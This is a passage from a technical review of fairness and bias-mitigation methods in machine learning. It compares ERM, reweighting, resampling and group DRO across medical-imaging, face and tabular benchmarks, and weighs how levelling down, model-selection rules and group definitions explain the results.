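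The researchers ranked the methods from 1 to 11 on each combination of data set and attribute, of which their description of the data lists 20. They then applied the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce, and the Nemenyi test, which sets a minimum difference between two average ranks:

minimum difference = q √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of comparisons, and q is a constant, about 3.22 for eleven methods at the usual 5% level. With 20 comparisons, two of the eleven methods must be about 3.4 places apart for the difference to be statistically significant.

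No method significantly beat ordinary training (ERM) on overall AUC, the worst group's AUC, or the gap between the best and worst groups. The same was true when models trained on one collection were tested on another, such as chest X-rays from a different hospital.

This result rules out a large and consistent advantage for any of these methods, but not a small one, and it does not show that mitigation made the models worse. A method that finished one place above or below ERM in all 20 comparisons would not count as significantly different from it. Ranks also don't show the size of a difference. The 20 comparisons are not fully independent either, since those for age and sex often use the same images. With only ten independent comparisons, the minimum significant difference would be 4.8 places.

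A group's AUC depends only on how the model ranks the members of that group, so it stays the same if the model raises or lowers all their predicted risks together. The extra missed cases among Ionescu and colleagues' simulated patients came largely from such a shift, so the tests on AUC could not have detected that harm, or the corresponding benefit when records undercount a group.

SWAD had the best average rank for overall and worst-group AUC but was not significantly better than ERM. Zong and colleagues suggest that it did well because it does not rely on assumptions about the cause of the bias, whereas most other methods each address only one cause and real data sets contain several.

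The rule for choosing among trained models had a clearer effect than any mitigation method. The usual rule keeps the model with the best overall performance. An alternative discards any model if another does at least as well on every group and better on at least one, then keeps the remaining model with the highest worst-group AUC. For ERM, the alternative had an average rank of about 1.5 among three rules, against 2.5 for the usual one. It significantly improved worst-group AUC without significantly reducing overall AUC. The researchers then used the alternative rule for every method in the main comparison, so their ERM baseline relied on group labels to choose the model and is stronger than ERM with the usual rule.

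### How often accuracy and fairness fell

The benchmark with the most outcomes uses tables of personal records. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks, such as predicting income, credit risk or reoffending. They applied the methods to seven types of model and ran each of the 938 combinations 50 times, with a new random split of the data each time.

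| Outcome after mitigation | Average share of cases | Range across measures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance fell significantly | 53% | 42–66% |
| Performance fell significantly, with a large effect | 42% | 34–53% |
| Fairness improved significantly | 46% | 24–59% |
| Both performance and fairness fell | 25% | |

The last row is the most worrying because mitigation reduced both accuracy and fairness in those cases. Even the most successful method beat the others in only 30% of cases.

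Several of the 11 performance measures behind these shares trade off against each other. A model that approves more loan applicants, for example, usually approves more who would repay but also more who would default, so some measures improve while others fall. A "large effect" is a change of at least 0.8 times the standard deviation across runs. If accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point, a loss of 0.4 points would qualify.

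The shares are also weak evidence about reweighting in particular. The 17 methods are 12 techniques, some in two or three versions, and most change the features, the learning objective or the finished predictions. Only one uses weights for each combination of group and label, and another creates artificial examples to make these combinations equally common.

The test data came from the same source as the training data, which favours ERM. In the income data, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income, so a model that uses sex or something correlated with it will be more accurate on new records of the same kind. Removing that information should therefore reduce accuracy, as Jones and colleagues' theory of fair representations predicts. The mitigated model would not necessarily be less accurate on data without this difference.

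### When a smaller gap means harm

Chen and colleagues compared each method with a deliberately crude baseline, which replaces a random share of the original model's predictions with the most common label. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 40% of men and 20% of women. Replacing half of all predictions with "low income" leaves 20% of men and 10% of women predicted to have a high income, so the gap falls from 20 points to 10. Replacing all of them closes the gap but makes the model useless. A mitigation method is worth using only if it loses less accuracy than the baseline does for the same reduction in the gap.

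The crude alternative is an extreme form of levelling down, and trained networks can do something similar. Zong and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that large image models usually reached equal performance by getting worse on the better-off group rather than better on the other. Often the models got worse on both groups.

In a recent audit of face analysis, Aslam and colleagues, whose mixed results with group DRO came up earlier, measured the gap as overall accuracy minus worst-group accuracy. Their results show how this gap can mislead. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, one of the two networks.

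| Data set | Overall accuracy, ERM → group DRO | Worst group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.34% → 89.41% | 65.91% → 72.73% | 26.43 → 16.68 |
| FairFace | 92.78% → 89.96% | 71.74% → 70.97% | 21.04 → 18.99 |
| CelebA | 98.94% → 98.67% | 91.43% → 89.62% | 7.51 → 9.04 |

On UTKFace, the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy narrowed by almost ten points. About 70% of that came from higher worst-group accuracy and 30% from lower overall accuracy. On FairFace, both accuracies fell, and the gap narrowed only because overall accuracy fell more. Both results would look like successes if judged only by the gap.

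Even the UTKFace gain is uncertain, because the worst group probably contained very few images. Overall accuracy is measured on many more images, and Group DRO lowered it in all six combinations of network and data set, by between 0.05 and 2.93 points.

Mitigation can also shift errors to other groups. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) studied American patients who received medication for opioid addiction. Their models overestimated how likely Black patients were to leave treatment early and how likely older patients were to stay for more than 180 days. The remedies they considered, including reweighting, fairness constraints and separate thresholds, reduced particular gaps but often raised error rates for other groups or reduced overall performance.

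Whether levelling down is acceptable depends on the use. Zong and colleagues argue that equal performance across groups matters most when a model is used to allocate something scarce, such as intensive-care beds, because giving more to one group leaves less for the others. In diagnosis, missing one patient's disease helps nobody else, so they recommend judging a model by its performance on the worst-off group. By that standard, a method that improves performance for every group is better even if it widens the gap between them.

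### Gains that depend on the kind of shift

Averages over many data sets can hide large gains on some of them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 data sets, and sorted the results by how the training and test data differed. They start by splitting a prediction into three factors, where y is the label, c the core features and a the attribute:

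P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y)/P(c)] × [P(a | y, c)/P(a | c)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which should hold anywhere. The second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. In the cows and camels example, if we leave out the core features, the second factor for "cow" is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 on grass and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 on sand. A model trained on those images would apply both values to new images, where they might be wrong.

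This gives four basic types of shift:

- *Spurious correlation.* The attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test.
- *Attribute imbalance.* Some values of the attribute are rare in training.
- *Class imbalance.* Some labels are rare in training.
- *Attribute generalisation.* Some values of the attribute are missing from training altogether.

In the main comparison, the methods had no attribute labels for training or validation, so resampling, reweighting and group DRO treated each class as a group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The groups used to measure it also take attributes into account if the data record them.

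| Data set | Types of shift | ERM | Resampling | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 68.3 |
| CXRMultisite | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 50.1 | 55.0 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1 | 70.0 | 71.9 | 73.1 |
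| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 80.4 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| CivilComments | Attribute and class imbalance | 63.2 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| NICO++ | Both imbalances, missing attributes | 35.0 | 30.6 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
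| ImageNetBG | Missing attributes | 76.8 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| Living17 | Missing attributes | 27.7 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 31.1 |

Group DRO did better than ERM on seven data sets and worse on five. It was 4.6 points better on average, but only 2.0 points better without CheXpert. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, do little for attribute imbalance, and bring no improvement when attributes are missing from training.

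Balancing also did some harm. On MIMIC-CXR, 15 of the 16 alternatives to ERM in the full results had lower worst-group accuracy. Resampling, reweighting and group DRO lost only one to two points, but these losses were larger than the variation between runs. Reweighting lost ten points on NICO++, though this result may be less meaningful. All three runs gave exactly 25.0%, and two other methods gave exactly 33.3% each time, which suggests that the worst group had only a few test images.

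The researchers also balanced the training of the network's internal features and its final classifier separately. Balancing only the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, while balancing only the features changed it by less than half a point. Under attribute imbalance, balancing the features raised it by 1.1 points and balancing the classifier had no effect. With missing attributes, each lowered it by 0.4 points.

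CheXpert appears in both this benchmark and MEDFAIR, with very different results, probably partly because the two used different measures. If a label is rare, ERM may rank patients well but give too few of them that label. Balancing the classes can correct this, which raises accuracy on the rare label but barely changes AUC. A different decision threshold might therefore have achieved much of the 33-point gain without retraining. The groups were also different, as MEDFAIR used demographic attributes and this comparison used classes.

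Yang and colleagues found that high worst-group accuracy tended to go with low worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the precision for the label where it is lowest. A diagnostic model can thus find more of the patients in its weakest group by raising many more false alarms.

The worst-group accuracies for ERM and Just Train Twice shown earlier alongside MARLA's come from the same runs as this benchmark. They match its results exactly on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, MultiNLI and CheXpert, so they are not independent evidence that Just Train Twice can do worse than ERM.

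### Where the shortcut is known

Mitigation has worked much better when researchers know the shortcut and have labels for it. Idrissi and colleagues found simple balancing competitive with more complicated methods on standard shortcut benchmarks. For example, subsampling reached 89.1% on Waterbirds. Those benchmarks have thousands of training images, while the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested group DRO with far fewer.

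Four of its five data sets came in two versions, each with 800 training images. The shortcut held for 98% of the images in both classes in one version, and in only one class in the other. The rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the fifth data set, which contained microscope images of ovarian follicles, follicle size was a natural shortcut.

The next table gives some of the results. Average group accuracy weights each combination of label and shortcut equally, so relying on the shortcut does not raise a model's score, even when the test set is unbalanced.

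| Data set and shortcut | Average group, ERM → group DRO | Worst group, ERM → group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark squares; background brightness, both classes | 51.1% → 61.3% | 1.8% → 50.3% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark, both classes | 51.3% → 56.3% | 7.3% → 4.8% |
| Blond hair; gender, both classes | 72.7% → 73.0% | 38.2% → 39.4% |
| Breast cancer in tissue; colour cast of the hospital, both classes | 55.3% → 72.6% | 9.2% → 53.9% |
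| Breast cancer in tissue; the same, one class | 75.4% → 81.0% | 42.1% → 75.6% |
| Follicle stage; follicle size | 72.5% → 79.2% | 48.1% → 66.7% |

Group DRO raised average group accuracy on all nine versions, by a mean of 6.6 points, and worst-group accuracy on eight, which are large gains for so little data. But the method that most often did best needed no group labels. It generates altered copies of the images, uses a reliable judge to select those that still belong to their original class, and adds them to the training data. In the experiment, a network trained on balanced data served as the judge in place of a human expert.

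Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate group DRO's contribution. The researchers chose the ERM models by overall validation accuracy, which favours models that use the shortcut, but chose the group DRO models by average group accuracy. They also applied group DRO to models that had already finished ordinary training, often for several hundred further passes and with strong regularisation. No ERM model received the same extra training and was chosen by the same rule, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the group weights from these other changes.

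The results also depend on good group labels. When the researchers identified groups automatically, by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, they got no usable groups for four of the nine versions. On the other five, group DRO still raised average group accuracy, but in most cases by less than it did with correct labels. On the smiling faces with the shortcut in both classes, worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with automatic labels and 4.8% with correct ones. This difference is probably due to luck in choosing the model, since each rare group had only two validation images.

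The face audit is a different case from these experiments, because nobody had shown that any of the attributes defining its groups was a shortcut for predicting gender. This may partly explain why its results were so uneven.

### Do badly chosen groups explain the failures?

The experiment with fifteen groupings suggests that these benchmarks differ because mitigation fails when the groups do not capture the cause of the bias. MEDFAIR fits this explanation well. Its groups were demographic, and weighting by sex or age alone cannot weaken a model's reliance on a shortcut such as a chest drain. MEDFAIR lists spurious correlations as a likely source of bias in only three of the ten data sets, and even in those three the groups were defined by age and sex.

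The most direct support comes from another part of *Change is Hard*, which compared models trained with and without attribute labels. The validation data had attribute labels in both cases. Training with the labels let group DRO use groups based on attributes as well as classes, and its performance improved greatly. The labels made no difference to methods that ignore groups, such as ERM. The rule for choosing models was the same, so better groups are the natural explanation. But researchers had already linked the attributes in many of these data sets to poor performance, so the result may not carry over to age or sex in medical images.

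*FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides weaker support. The researchers tested 20 large pre-trained models on 17 medical data sets and found that the disparities on each data set tended to be the same whichever model they used. Existing mitigation methods had limited effect when the researchers fine-tuned only a small part of a model. The consistent disparities point to a cause in the data. Demographic groups might fail to capture that cause, but it could equally be a disease that is harder to see in one group, or wrong labels. Zong and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2022), who found that wrong labels in CheXpert are much more common in some groups than in others. Changing the training weights cannot correct wrong labels in the test data.

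Model selection is a serious rival explanation because it can have as large an effect as mitigation. Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy each rule for stopping training lost on six data sets, compared with choosing the model with the best test results.

| Rule, applied to validation data | Average loss in points | Loss on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 0.4 |
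| Highest balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Highest AUC | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 |

A mitigated model chosen by the first rule could therefore beat an ERM model chosen by the last one by 13 points on average, even if mitigation did nothing. The best rule in the table needs only class labels. Differences in selection rules might explain some published gains over ERM, and why those gains disappear in benchmarks that choose all models the same way. They cannot explain the gain from attribute labels, where the rule did not change.

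Tuning is harder to assess. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, whereas Chen and colleagues used default settings for their conventional models. Group DRO needs strong regularisation or early stopping to keep its weights from losing their effect in a large network, so a benchmark without them could make well-chosen groups look useless.

The last alternative explanation is that shortcuts still work in the test data, which favours ERM however good the groups are. This probably explains much of the loss on personal records and some of MEDFAIR's results. But MEDFAIR found no significant gain from mitigation on data from other hospitals and scanners either. That counts against the explanation only if the shortcuts stopped working there, and they may not have, since a chest drain can be as good a clue to a collapsed lung in one hospital as in another.

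To separate these explanations on medical images, researchers would have to train some models with demographic groups and others with groups based on a suspected shortcut, choose all the models by the same rule, and test them on images where the shortcut fails. Alloula and colleagues came closest with their pacemaker data, but they had created the association themselves.
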